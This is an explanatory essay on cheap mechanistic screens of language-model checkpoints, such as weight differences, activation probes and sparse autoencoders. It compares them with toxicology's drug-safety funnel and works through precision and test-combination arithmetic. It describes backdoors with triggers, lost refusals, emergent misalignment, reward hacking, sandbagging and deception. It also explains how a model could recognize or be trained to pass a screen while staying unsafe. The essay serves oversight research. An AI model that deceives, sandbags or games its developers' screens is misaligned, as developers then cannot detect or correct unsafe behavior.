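# Cheap mechanistic screens of model checkpoints before behavioral evaluation

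## What a checkpoint screen is and what it reads

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well or scores well on tasks its developer sets. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume a run that crashes and compare the model at different stages of training. The word "checkpoint" also covers a fine-tuned model, which is a finished model that someone has trained further on a smaller set of new data and submitted for review.

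Checkpoints accumulate quickly during training. *SwaFlow* (2026), a research release of seven small language models, includes 386 checkpoints, and the team saved more than it published. The open model OLMo-3-7B comes with roughly 1,500, one for about every 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) of a 6.1-trillion-token training run. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which follows how character traits form during that run, covers 17 of those checkpoints.

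A researcher can skip the remaining checkpoints, but a developer who has to decide which version to release has less freedom. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, describes evaluating several "snapshots" during training. Anthropic then bases its risk judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

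Behavioral evaluation means giving a checkpoint inputs and judging its outputs or actions. This is cheap for single questions but expensive when the model works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and corrects itself, because each step takes at least one model call and a task can take dozens of steps (*EarlyEval*, 2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800 in fees. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 tasks with a three-hour limit on each, one full pass cost an estimated $285 for the cheapest model and $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These benchmarks measure capability, but safety tests of agents incur the same kind of cost. Even at $800 per checkpoint, testing 386 checkpoints once would cost about $309,000.

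Some behavioral evaluations also need human experts. Anthropic had specialists try to get dangerous biological and chemical help from the model. In another exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, spent 16 hours designing a defense against an engineered plant pathogen, and independent specialists graded the results. Repeating this for hundreds of checkpoints would be impractical. Time can also be short. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it widely.

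A mechanistic screen is a proposed way to prioritize behavioral testing. It gives a checkpoint a score or a flag based on its training logs, weights or internal activations, without assessing anything the model writes. A developer can use the result to decide which checkpoints to test first, which to test hardest and which to hold back. Whether a given screen is useful depends on how many unsafe checkpoints it passes and how many there were to begin with.

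A checkpoint needs behavioral evaluation whether it passes the screen or is flagged. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner of this sort and concludes that its score is not enough to certify safety without behavioral evaluation. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), an abnormal pattern in the weights shows that something is wrong, but a behavioral test is needed to find out what the model responds to.

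Internal screens can also detect differences that a refusal test would miss. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares two checkpoints that both refused almost all harmful benchmark requests. They differed internally according to whether earlier training had exposed them to harmful material, and the same later update affected them differently. But an internal reading is unnecessary if the model's output or the input text carries the same information, so *ObserverBench* (2026) starts by checking whether the output is sufficient, then whether the input text is.

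### The objects a screen can read

Training software already keeps a log, and its main entry is the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions were from the right answers on the latest batch of data. Training lowers the loss by using the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The log often includes the gradient norm, which is the overall size of that list, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A large norm means that small changes to the weights could change the loss on the current batch a lot. Both numbers describe how the learning went but don't show what the model learned, so a run that teaches a model to insult its users can have as smooth a loss curve as one that teaches it to be polite.

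The weights sit in matrices, rectangular grids of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies the numbers it receives by its matrices. A screen can compute statistics of a matrix, such as its overall size, without feeding the model a single word. (For a matrix, the square root of the sum of squares goes by the name of Frobenius norm.) Often the more useful object is the weight difference,

ΔW = W(checkpoint) − W(reference),

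where the reference is a trusted model, usually the one before fine-tuning. The subtraction removes everything the two models share and leaves what the latest training changed. Many fine-tuned models circulate as LoRA adapters, small sets of added matrices that alter a model while its original weights stay as they were. Such an adapter already encodes the weight difference, so no subtraction is necessary.

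A developer screening its own training run normally has a reference model, but an outside auditor may not. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 deliberately sabotaged models, assumes that the auditor has neither a trusted reference nor the training data, and so cannot use any check that starts from ΔW.

Reading anything else requires running the model. Each layer turns the text into lists of numbers, often several thousand for every token, and passes them to the next layer. These numbers are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Writing an answer takes a forward pass for each token of the answer, while reading activations can take as little as one per prompt and produces no answer to grade. These two differences account for most of the saving over a behavioral test.

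A list of numbers is also a point in space, and a direction in that space can represent a concept. Suppose a model's activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give the points (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1). The group averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from the harmless group toward the harmful one. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 in the same direction.

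Projecting a point onto this direction means measuring how far along the arrow it lies. We compute this by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For (4, 5), this gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4.

| Prompt | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request A | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Harmful request B | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Harmless request A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Harmless request B | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
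| A new request | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

The harmful requests average 7.0 and the harmless ones 2.0, a gap of 5. Within each group the projections scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the gap is 8.3 standard deviations wide. Messenger calls this quantity the separation:

separation = (average harmful projection − average harmless projection) / pooled standard deviation.

Suppose further training moves the two harmful requests to (1, 2) and (3, 2) but does not move the harmless ones. The harmful projections on the same arrow drop to 2.2 and 3.4, the gap shrinks to 0.8 and the separation falls to 1.3. The model now barely separates harmful requests from harmless ones along this direction, which may mean that it has stopped refusing the harmful ones.

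A linear probe uses the same arithmetic, but a training procedure picks the direction and a cut-off from labeled examples. With a cut-off of 4.5, halfway between the group averages, a probe would class the new request in the table as harmless. Probes usually classify one prompt at a time, whereas the separation describes a whole model. *GAVEL* (2026) mentions that directions can be used for steering as well as measurement. Adding a direction to the activations while the model runs can change its behavior, which gives a researcher some evidence on whether the model uses the direction a screen measures.

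Directions and probes require researchers to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relaxes that requirement. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction in the set is called a latent, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They measured how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning, then ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased. One near the top responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters.

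### What counts as unsafe

No screen detects unsafety in general. Six kinds of unsafe checkpoint come up in the research, and they leave different traces.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Hughes and colleagues describe, for example, a model that declines to help someone inflate the popularity of their online content but complies when the same request ends in "pls". The trigger can also be a subject, such as any mention of a certain public figure. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, points out that ordinary testing is weak against backdoors because they stay dormant until the trigger appears.

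Lost refusals are easier to see. Fine-tuning a model or editing its weights directly can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Messenger cites a survey that found 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The modified models complied with 74–80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals. A developer can also end up with a model that doesn't refuse by accident, for instance by deploying a base model that never had safety training.

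A broad persona shift, which researchers call emergent misalignment, occurs when training on bad examples from one narrow subject changes a model's behavior well outside that subject. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly.

Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task, for example by cheating on coding problems. A test designed to detect something else can miss it. A reward-hacking model that Wang and colleagues trained scored 0% on their core misalignment test, although it had become more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight.

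A dangerous capability is something harmful a model can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A checkpoint could have that ability without any tendency to behave badly, and a screen for bad conduct would then have nothing to detect.

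The last kind is strategic deception, in which a model misleads its developers to achieve some aim, perhaps by behaving well only during tests or by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging or long-horizon strategic deception. But it also ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, so this finding is weaker evidence than it would be for a model worse at avoiding detection. Internal evidence does not settle the question either, because a signal can pass all the checks in *ObserverBench* and still not establish deception or intent.

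A screen's design determines which problems it can catch. Messenger's scanner measures three concepts: harmful content, attempts to hijack the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. Messenger places deception outside the scanner's scope, so a deceptive checkpoint could pass with a high score.

### The order of cost

The sensible order for running the checks is from cheapest to dearest, with each step looking at something the previous one could not reach.

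| What the check reads | What has to run | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Nothing new | The records already exist |
| Weights, ΔW or a LoRA adapter | Arithmetic on a stored file | Under one second on a single processor thread for a small adapter (*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) |
| Activations on a few prompts | About a hundred forward passes | 10–40 seconds on a graphics processor (Messenger) |
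| SAE latents before and after training | Forward passes through two models, plus a trained SAE | 44 prompts, once an SAE with 2.1 million latents exists (Wang and colleagues) |

Weight checks are fast, so they suit the largest collections of models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes them for whole public hubs of adapters, where running every model would be impractical. But Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference models for comparison, and that it was much less effective on large, complex ones.

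The work of comparing SAE latents is mostly in building the SAE. Once they had the SAE, Wang and colleagues could tell the misaligned models in their study from the aligned ones by the change in latent activity on a single prompt. A developer can reuse the same SAE on many checkpoints, as long as training does not change the model's internal representations so much that the SAE no longer fits. Wang and colleagues studied only brief fine-tuning and warn that longer training may require other tools.

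Some behavioral tests are nearly as quick as the screens. Messenger took two to three minutes to run 20 harmful prompts on each model, and 10–40 seconds to scan it. A screen would hardly be worth building if it only saved a developer from running those 20 prompts. It would be more useful if it reduced the need for the three-hour agent tasks and the panels of experts.

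## How toxicology filters drug candidates before human trials

Drug companies also have a final test, a trial in people, that is too expensive to run on every candidate. *Advancing predictive toxicology* (Masarone, Beckwith et al., 2025) describes a funnel that starts with more than 20,000 molecules and ends with one approved drug. A failed project costs about $1 million if it ends in early research and over $2.6 billion if it ends in the last clinical stages. Safety problems stop 56% of projects, so companies run the cheap tests first to try to find failures early.

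### From computer prediction to animal studies

The cheapest test is a computer model that estimates a molecule's toxicity from its structure, using data on earlier compounds. Chemists can run it before making the molecule, and it helps them decide which candidates to make, redesign or drop. Masarone and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Ignota Labs, want wider use of such models, but they list obstacles that include limited data and molecules unlike those in the model's training data.

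The Ames test comes next and checks whether a compound causes mutations, which can lead to cancer. The laboratory adds the compound to *Salmonella* bacteria that have a defect in a gene for making histidine, a nutrient they need, on a plate without histidine. Only bacteria in which a new mutation has repaired the defect can form colonies, so a large number of colonies means the compound causes mutations. The laboratory repeats the test with rat liver enzymes because the body can turn a harmless compound into a harmful one. According to *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data*, regulators require the Ames test before human use, and its results correlate with those of two-year rodent cancer studies. After a positive result, a company can drop the compound, redesign it or pay for animal studies to find out how serious the risk is.

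The hERG test is used to identify drugs that could disturb heart rhythm. hERG is a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells as they reset after each beat. A drug that blocks the channel delays the reset, which lengthens a part of the heart trace called the QT interval and can set off a fatal arrhythmia. Regulators began to focus on this in the 1990s, after otherwise healthy people died while taking the antihistamine Seldane (*Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*). The laboratory exposes cells with the channel to increasing concentrations of the drug to find the concentration that halves the current. The company proceeds if this is far above the concentration expected in patients' blood, but usually redesigns the molecule or investigates further if the two are close.

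Animal studies come next, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires them in two species, normally a rodent such as the rat and a non-rodent such as the dog. Researchers give the animals repeated doses, up to levels that cause harm, and examine their organs. Severe damage at low doses can end a project. Otherwise, the results help set the first human dose, with a default safety factor of 10. For example, if the animal data suggest that 50 mg is safe for a person, the trial would start at 5 mg or less.

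### How often the assays are right

Sensitivity is the share of harmful compounds that a test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it passes. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity.

Tests for genetic damage have high sensitivity but low specificity when companies use them together. *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* describes how Kirkland and colleagues checked a set of three such tests against more than 700 chemicals. Of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents, 93% tested positive on at least one test. So did about 80% of the 177 chemicals that don't, which puts the specificity of the set at about 20%. Combining tests this way lowers specificity because a harmless compound has to pass all of them. If three tests each passed 60% of harmless compounds and their errors were independent, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22% of harmless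 compounds would pass all three.

A test that is accurate on average can also perform poorly on a particular class of chemicals. In early work on nitrosamines, a family of chemicals that includes many carcinogens, the Ames test gave negative results for 9 of 18 compounds known to cause cancer in rodents (*Ames test study designs for nitrosamine mutagenicity testing*).

The heart-rhythm tests have the opposite weakness. *Can Nonclinical Repolarization Assays Predict the Results of Clinical Thorough QT Studies?* (Park, Gintant and colleagues) compared preclinical results with human trials designed to measure the QT interval, using 150 drug applications from an FDA database. The table gives the results as *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* (Valentin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) reports them. An effect counts as a warning only if it occurs at a concentration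 not too far above that in patients, and each column sets a different limit. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, for between 30 and 74 drugs.

| Assay | Up to 3 times | Up to 10 times | Up to 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| hERG channel in cells | 15%, 89% | 33%, 91% | 50%, 92% |
| Electrical signal in animal heart tissue | 0%, 89% | 19%, 94% | 19%, 91% |
| QT interval in dogs and monkeys | 18%, 100% | 15%, 100% | 57%, 91% |

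Even with the most generous limit, the hERG test missed half of the drugs that lengthened the QT interval in people. Of the 43 drugs that lengthened the interval, 28 had shown no warning in any of the available assays.

Missing data explain some of this. Only 9 of those 28 drugs had results from all three assays. For one of the others, the FDA had received a single hERG measurement at one concentration, and the company later supplied a positive heart-tissue result. Half of the 28 drugs had effects under 10 milliseconds. Animal studies can easily miss an effect that small because they typically use four animals, while the human trials use several dozen people (*Cardiovascular safety pharmacology*).

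Measured sensitivity also depends on the choice of test cases. An earlier review of published studies on 40 drugs, which Valentin and colleagues also cite, put the sensitivity of animal QT measurements at 91%, compared with 57% in the FDA files. The review used each published result as reported, whereas the analysis of FDA files applied one definition of a positive human result throughout. A high detection rate for a checkpoint screen is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the test cases came from.

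### How well animal findings match human harm

The most cited figures on animal studies come from a survey of twelve drug companies. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000) covers 221 toxic effects that 150 compounds had caused in people. It includes only effects serious enough to end development, limit the dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take the drug. Company toxicologists checked whether animals had shown harm in the same organ system, and found that they had in 71% of cases. Non-rodents alone matched 63% and rodents alone 43%.

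The match between animal and human toxicity was best for blood (91%), gut (85%) and heart (80%). It was much worse for skin and liver, where toxic effects ended drug development in 64% of skin cases and 55% of liver cases. About 90% of the animal studies that failed to predict an effect had reached the highest dose the animals could tolerate, so weak doses do not explain most of the misses.

The 71% figure measures only sensitivity. Olson and colleagues did not collect cases where animals fell ill and people didn't, so their survey cannot show how many good drugs the animal tests would reject. It also leaves out compounds that were too toxic in animals to reach people, where the tests may have done the most good. The standard for a match was loose, since diarrhea in dogs could count as predicting nausea in patients. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* criticizes others for citing the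 survey as proof that animal tests work. A Japanese study of 1,256 adverse reactions to 142 approved drugs found that animal data could predict 48% of them (*Animal to human translation*).

Liu and Fan (2026), in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans*, used a much larger collection of 7,565 drugs and also counted the animal findings that did not recur in people. They report two likelihood ratios:

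positive ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

inverse negative ratio = specificity / (1 − sensitivity)

A warning multiplies the odds of harm by the positive ratio, and a clean result divides them by the inverse negative ratio. If either ratio is 1, the corresponding result carries no information. For the hERG test at 30 times the patient concentration, the positive ratio is 0.50 / 0.08 = 6.3 and the inverse negative ratio is 0.92 / 0.50 = 1.8.

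Animal studies show the same imbalance. For small-molecule drugs, the positive ratio was 16.1 for neutropenia (a shortage of certain white blood cells) and 10.1 for anemia. Vague categories had lower ratios, such as 2.2 for "hepatotoxicity". But when Liu and Fan grouped effects by organ system, most of the inverse negative ratios were close to 1, so the absence of a problem in animals was weak evidence of its absence in people. They had to estimate the number of true negatives, because nobody looks for every possible effect of every drug.

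This finding and another well-known result can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Monticello and colleagues (2017) studied 182 drugs and found that 86% of clean animal results were followed by clean human results. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Safety and Toxicology* (2018), Brian Berridge of the drug company GSK cited that study as evidence that current testing protects patients well. But the 86% depends on how common harm is. If only 14% of drugs were harmful, a test that passed every drug would also be right about 86% of them. A developer could similarly overrate a checkpoint screen by counting how many of the passed checkpoints turned out safe when nearly all of them were safe to begin with.

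### Two drugs that passed

In a 1993 trial of the hepatitis B drug fialuridine at the US National Institutes of Health, seven of fifteen patients developed liver failure and five died. Animal studies had not predicted this. The drug damages mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. It enters human mitochondria through a transport protein that rodent mitochondria lack. The damage also took weeks to build up, so a short study would have missed it. The Ames and hERG tests could not have detected the problem, since neither measures damage to mitochondria.

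TGN1412 was an antibody that activates immune cells. In 2006, six volunteers in London received about 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and all six had a life-threatening immune reaction within hours. The human cells that overreacted carry the antibody's target on their surface. Because the corresponding monkey cells lack that target, monkeys could not have shown the reaction at any dose, and the large safety margin gave the volunteers no protection.

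Researchers responded by building tests that expose human blood cells to an antibody and measure the immune signals they release. The FDA now recommends these tests as an additional safeguard. But Vessillier and colleagues (2015), whom the agency cites on this point, found that the whole-blood version poorly predicted the TGN1412 reaction, so even a test designed in response to a known failure has to be checked against it.

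### What the FDA asks of a replacement

The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* (2025) proposes replacing many animal studies with human cell systems and computer models, starting with antibody drugs. One early step would shorten six-month monkey studies to three months when one-month studies and the new methods show no safety concerns. The agency wants animal studies to be the exception within three to five years.

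Under the roadmap, a new method must protect patients at least as well as the animal study it replaces. To show this, researchers would test the method on past drugs whose effects in people are known, in studies registered in advance. They would then test new drugs with both the method and animals and see which agrees better with the clinical results. Several laboratories would have to get the same answer for the same drug. The FDA would approve a method only for a stated purpose, and would keep comparing its predictions with what happens in trials and after a drug goes on sale.

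One candidate, the Liver-Chip, grows human liver cells under flowing liquid. In a validation study, it identified 87% of the tested drugs that had injured patients' livers. That sensitivity is good, but a regulator would also need to know how many harmless drugs the chip flagged.

### How far the comparison with checkpoints goes

Toxicologists start with the cheapest test, and a model developer can likewise start with the check that needs the least compute. But a compound that passes the Ames test still goes through the hERG test, because the two detect different harms. Similarly, a checkpoint with normal weights still needs an activation check if the developer is worried that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

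Building screens around known mechanisms also makes sense. The hERG test is useful because researchers know how a blocked channel can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The nearest equivalent in a language model is a direction in its activations that researchers can steer along to change its refusals. But a test of one mechanism misses harm that arises through another. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval by acting on other ion channels or changing the heart rate. Similarly, a model might comply with harmful requests even when its activations along the measured direction look normal.

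Toxicologists validate assays on compounds whose effects they already know, and AI researchers can similarly validate screens on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. A set containing only flawed models would leave the same gap as the Olson survey. It can give a miss rate, but measuring false positives also requires safe models, preferably ones that have had ordinary fine-tuning.

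Drugs still go through human trials after preclinical tests, and doctors report side effects once a drug is on sale. For a model, behavioral evaluation corresponds to the human trials, and monitoring after release corresponds to the side-effect reports.

The comparison is weaker on biology. A rat can stand in for a patient because common ancestry gave them most of the same organs and much of the same chemistry. Nothing comparable links a statistic of a weight matrix to how a model treats its users, so researchers have to establish that link by experiment, and may have to do it again for each new model family. However, checkpoint screens examine the model the developer plans to release, which avoids the kind of error that differences between monkey and human cells can cause in drug testing. A probe or SAE built on one model may still not fit another.

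Checkpoints also have no equivalent of a dose. Toxicologists can raise a drug's concentration until harm appears and then keep patients well below that level, but a developer can't make a backdoored model safe by releasing it at a lower dose. Developers can strengthen a direction inside the model and see when its behavior changes, but nobody knows how to convert that strength to the conditions of ordinary use, so they can't set a margin like toxicology's tenfold safety factor.

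Toxicology also has a larger record of outcomes. Regulators have decades of Ames results, and Liu and Fan could draw on thousands of drugs that companies had tested in both animals and people. The sabotaged models in *ToxScreen* are far fewer, and they may not resemble the unsafe checkpoints that arise by accident in a real training run.

The last difference is that a molecule cannot adapt to the assay. It blocks the hERG channel to the same degree whether or not anyone is measuring. Chemists do redesign molecules until they pass, so the candidates as a group adapt to the test, but each new molecule is still tested against the same channel. Developers can adapt a language model to a screen more directly, by training it to score well. That training, or repeatedly choosing the checkpoints that score best, may produce a model that passes but is still unsafe. A capable model may also recognize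 the prompts used in an activation check and process them differently from ordinary requests. It can't do that when the screen reads only stored weights, but training can still change those weights in ways that affect the result. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one screen out of both training and checkpoint selection.

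## Calculating what a screen has to achieve

Suppose a developer has 1,000 checkpoints to review and 2% of them are unsafe. The screen catches 85% of unsafe checkpoints and wrongly flags 2.2% of safe ones. Bulut (2026) measured these rates in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, where a weight screen tested on one kind of backdoor caught 40 of 47 unsafe models and flagged 7 of 320 safe ones.

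### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

The batch contains 20 unsafe checkpoints and 980 safe ones. The screen catches about 17 of the 20 and passes the other 3. It also flags 21 safe checkpoints, so fewer than half of the checkpoints it flags are unsafe. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for a batch in which 30% of checkpoints are unsafe.

| | 2% unsafe | 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
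| Unsafe checkpoints the screen catches | 17 of 20 | 255 of 300 |
| Unsafe checkpoints it passes | 3 | 45 |
| Safe checkpoints it flags | 21 of 980 | 15 of 700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44% | 94% |
| Share of passed checkpoints that are safe | 99.7% | 93.9% |

The last two rows are the positive predictive value, also called precision, and the negative predictive value. Write π for the prevalence, s1 for the screen's sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. Then

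precision = π·s1 / (π·s1 + (1 − π)·f).

The screen is equally accurate in both columns. Expressed as likelihood ratios, a measure taken from toxicology, a flag multiplies the odds that a checkpoint is unsafe by 39, and a pass divides them by 6.6. At 2% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 49, so a flag raises them only to 39 to 49. Of the checkpoints that pass, 99.7% are safe, but that is only slightly higher than the 98% that were safe before the screen ran.

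A high AUROC does not prevent this problem, since AUROC does not depend on prevalence. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and flag sessions an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions under attack, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or 12 false alerts for every true one. If half the sessions were attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be correct. The researchers also audited eleven published detector evaluations. In the test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies, far more than a security team is likely to see.

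Precision also depends on the choice of safe cases. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks, precision at 2% ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A checkpoint screen could have the same problem if researchers measured its false-positive rate on routine fine-tunes and a developer then used it on more unusual ones.

Solving the precision formula for the false-positive rate gives the highest rate a screen can have. When 2% of checkpoints are unsafe and a screen catches 85% of them, at least half of its flags will be right only if it flags at most 0.85 × 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 1.7% of safe checkpoints. For nine flags in ten to be right, the limit is 0.19%, or about 2 of the 980 safe checkpoints in a batch of 1,000.

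A developer rarely knows the prevalence, but can estimate it from q, the share of all checkpoints that the screen flags:

q = π·s1 + (1 − π)·f, so π = (q − f) / (s1 − f).

In the first batch q is 3.8%, and the formula gives back 2%. When unsafe checkpoints are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false-positive rate. If the true false-positive rate were 3.8% instead of 2.2%, which Bulut's data do not rule out, the screen would also raise 38 flags on a batch with no unsafe checkpoints. The developer would have to evaluate some of the flagged checkpoints to tell the two cases apart.

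### Two ways to combine a screen with behavioral evaluation

One option is to reject every checkpoint the screen flags and evaluate the rest ("reject on flag"). The other is to evaluate only the flagged checkpoints and accept the rest ("evaluate on flag"). Let s2 be the sensitivity of the behavioral evaluation, and suppose for now that the screen and the evaluation make mistakes independently.

Under reject on flag, an unsafe checkpoint gets through only if both tests miss it. The screen misses a share 1 − s1 and the evaluation misses 1 − s2 of those, so

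share caught = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2).

Under evaluate on flag, both tests have to catch the checkpoint:

share caught = s1·s2.

With s1 = 0.85 and s2 = 0.90, reject on flag catches 98.5% of unsafe checkpoints and evaluate on flag catches 76.5%. If the developer has the capacity to evaluate every checkpoint, doing so without a screen would catch 90%, so evaluate on flag would be less safe than no screen. Of the 20 unsafe checkpoints in the first batch, an average of about 0.3 get through under reject on flag, 2 with no screen, and 4.7 under evaluate on flag.

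Medical statisticians call reject on flag the OR rule and evaluate on flag the AND rule (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*). The OR rule catches more disease and raises more false alarms. The same happens with checkpoints if the behavioral evaluation also fails some safe ones. If it fails 5% of them, reject on flag loses about 69 of the 980 safe checkpoints, evaluate on flag loses 1, and evaluation alone loses 49.

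### When both tests miss the same models

Errors on different tests may not be independent, because some unsafe checkpoints are hard for every test to detect. If a backdoor responds only to a rare phrase, an activation screen and a behavioral evaluation that both use ordinary prompts will probably both miss it. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because test manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on each other.

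A covariance term, c, corrects for this. It is the share of unsafe checkpoints that both tests catch, minus the s1·s2 that independence predicts. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the corrected formulas:

reject on flag = 1 − [(1 − s1)(1 − s2) + c]

evaluate on flag = s1·s2 + c

The largest possible c is the smaller of the two sensitivities minus their product (*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*). Here that is 0.85 − 0.765 = 0.085.

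| Overlap between the two tests' misses | c | Reject on flag catches | Evaluate on flag catches | Evaluation catches, of the unsafe checkpoints the screen passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 0 | 0.985 | 0.765 | 90% |
| Halfway to the maximum | 0.0425 | 0.943 | 0.808 | 62% |
| Maximum | 0.085 | 0.900 | 0.850 | 33% |

Reject on flag catches fewer bad checkpoints, and evaluate on flag catches more, when the screen and the evaluation tend to miss the same ones. At the maximum overlap, the evaluation catches every bad checkpoint that the screen catches, so rejecting the flagged checkpoints adds no safety. Evaluate on flag then catches every bad checkpoint that the screen flags, but it can never catch more than the weaker test does alone.

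The last column matters to anyone who evaluates the models a screen has passed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among the cases the first one passed. A behavioral evaluation that catches 90% of unsafe models in a validation study could catch only a third of those that remain after screening, because the screen has already removed the ones that are easy to catch.

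Fanshawe and colleagues show how wrong the independence assumption can be. They looked at patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers, and under independence a second test would have raised the combined sensitivity to 0.990. It stayed at 0.900 because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating the same test is an extreme case.

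*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than independence would predict, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the point to AI safety in general, where combining protective measures multiplies their benefit only if they fail independently.

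There is little direct evidence for checkpoint screens. Bulut ran a low-compute behavioral check on the same 47 backdoored models. It caught 7 that the weight screen missed and missed 1 that the weight screen caught, so together they caught all 47. This is encouraging, but it tells us almost nothing about c because the behavioral check missed only one model. Even if the checks were independent, there was an 85% chance that the weight screen would catch that model. A useful study would need many more models that the evaluation misses, and would have to report both results for each model.

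### How many evaluations each arrangement saves

Reject on flag saves one evaluation for every flagged checkpoint, so it saves the share q. Evaluate on flag saves 1 − q.

| | 2% unsafe | 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Reject on flag: evaluations still needed | 962 (4% saved) | 729 (27% saved) |
| Evaluate on flag: evaluations still needed | 38 (96% saved) | 271 (73% saved) |

At the $800 per evaluation mentioned earlier, evaluating all 1,000 checkpoints costs $800,000. If 2% are unsafe, reject on flag saves about $31,000 but throws away 21 good checkpoints, or roughly $1,400 saved per good checkpoint lost. If a developer values a good checkpoint at more than that, the savings don't cover the loss, and the main reason to use reject on flag is extra safety. Evaluate on flag saves about $769,000.

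The price of an evaluation varies widely. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, cost $43 to run on the cheapest model in its price comparison and $3,272 on the most expensive. *EarlyEval* reports that running the most expensive model it lists once through a set of programming tasks that involve images cost more than $2,200. A screen saves the same percentage whatever the evaluation costs, but at $43 per evaluation a developer may prefer to evaluate every checkpoint.

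Often the budget won't cover evaluating every checkpoint, and then evaluating only the flagged ones looks much better. If the developer can afford only 38 evaluations and picks checkpoints at random, it will catch 0.7 of the 20 unsafe ones on average. Running the same 38 evaluations on flagged checkpoints catches about 15. Omenn and Lave (1986) argued from a similar position in *Cost-effectiveness of short-term tests for carcinogenicity*. Most chemicals that people encountered had not had a proper cancer test, and Omenn and Lave judged laboratory tests on cells accurate enough to start screening them.

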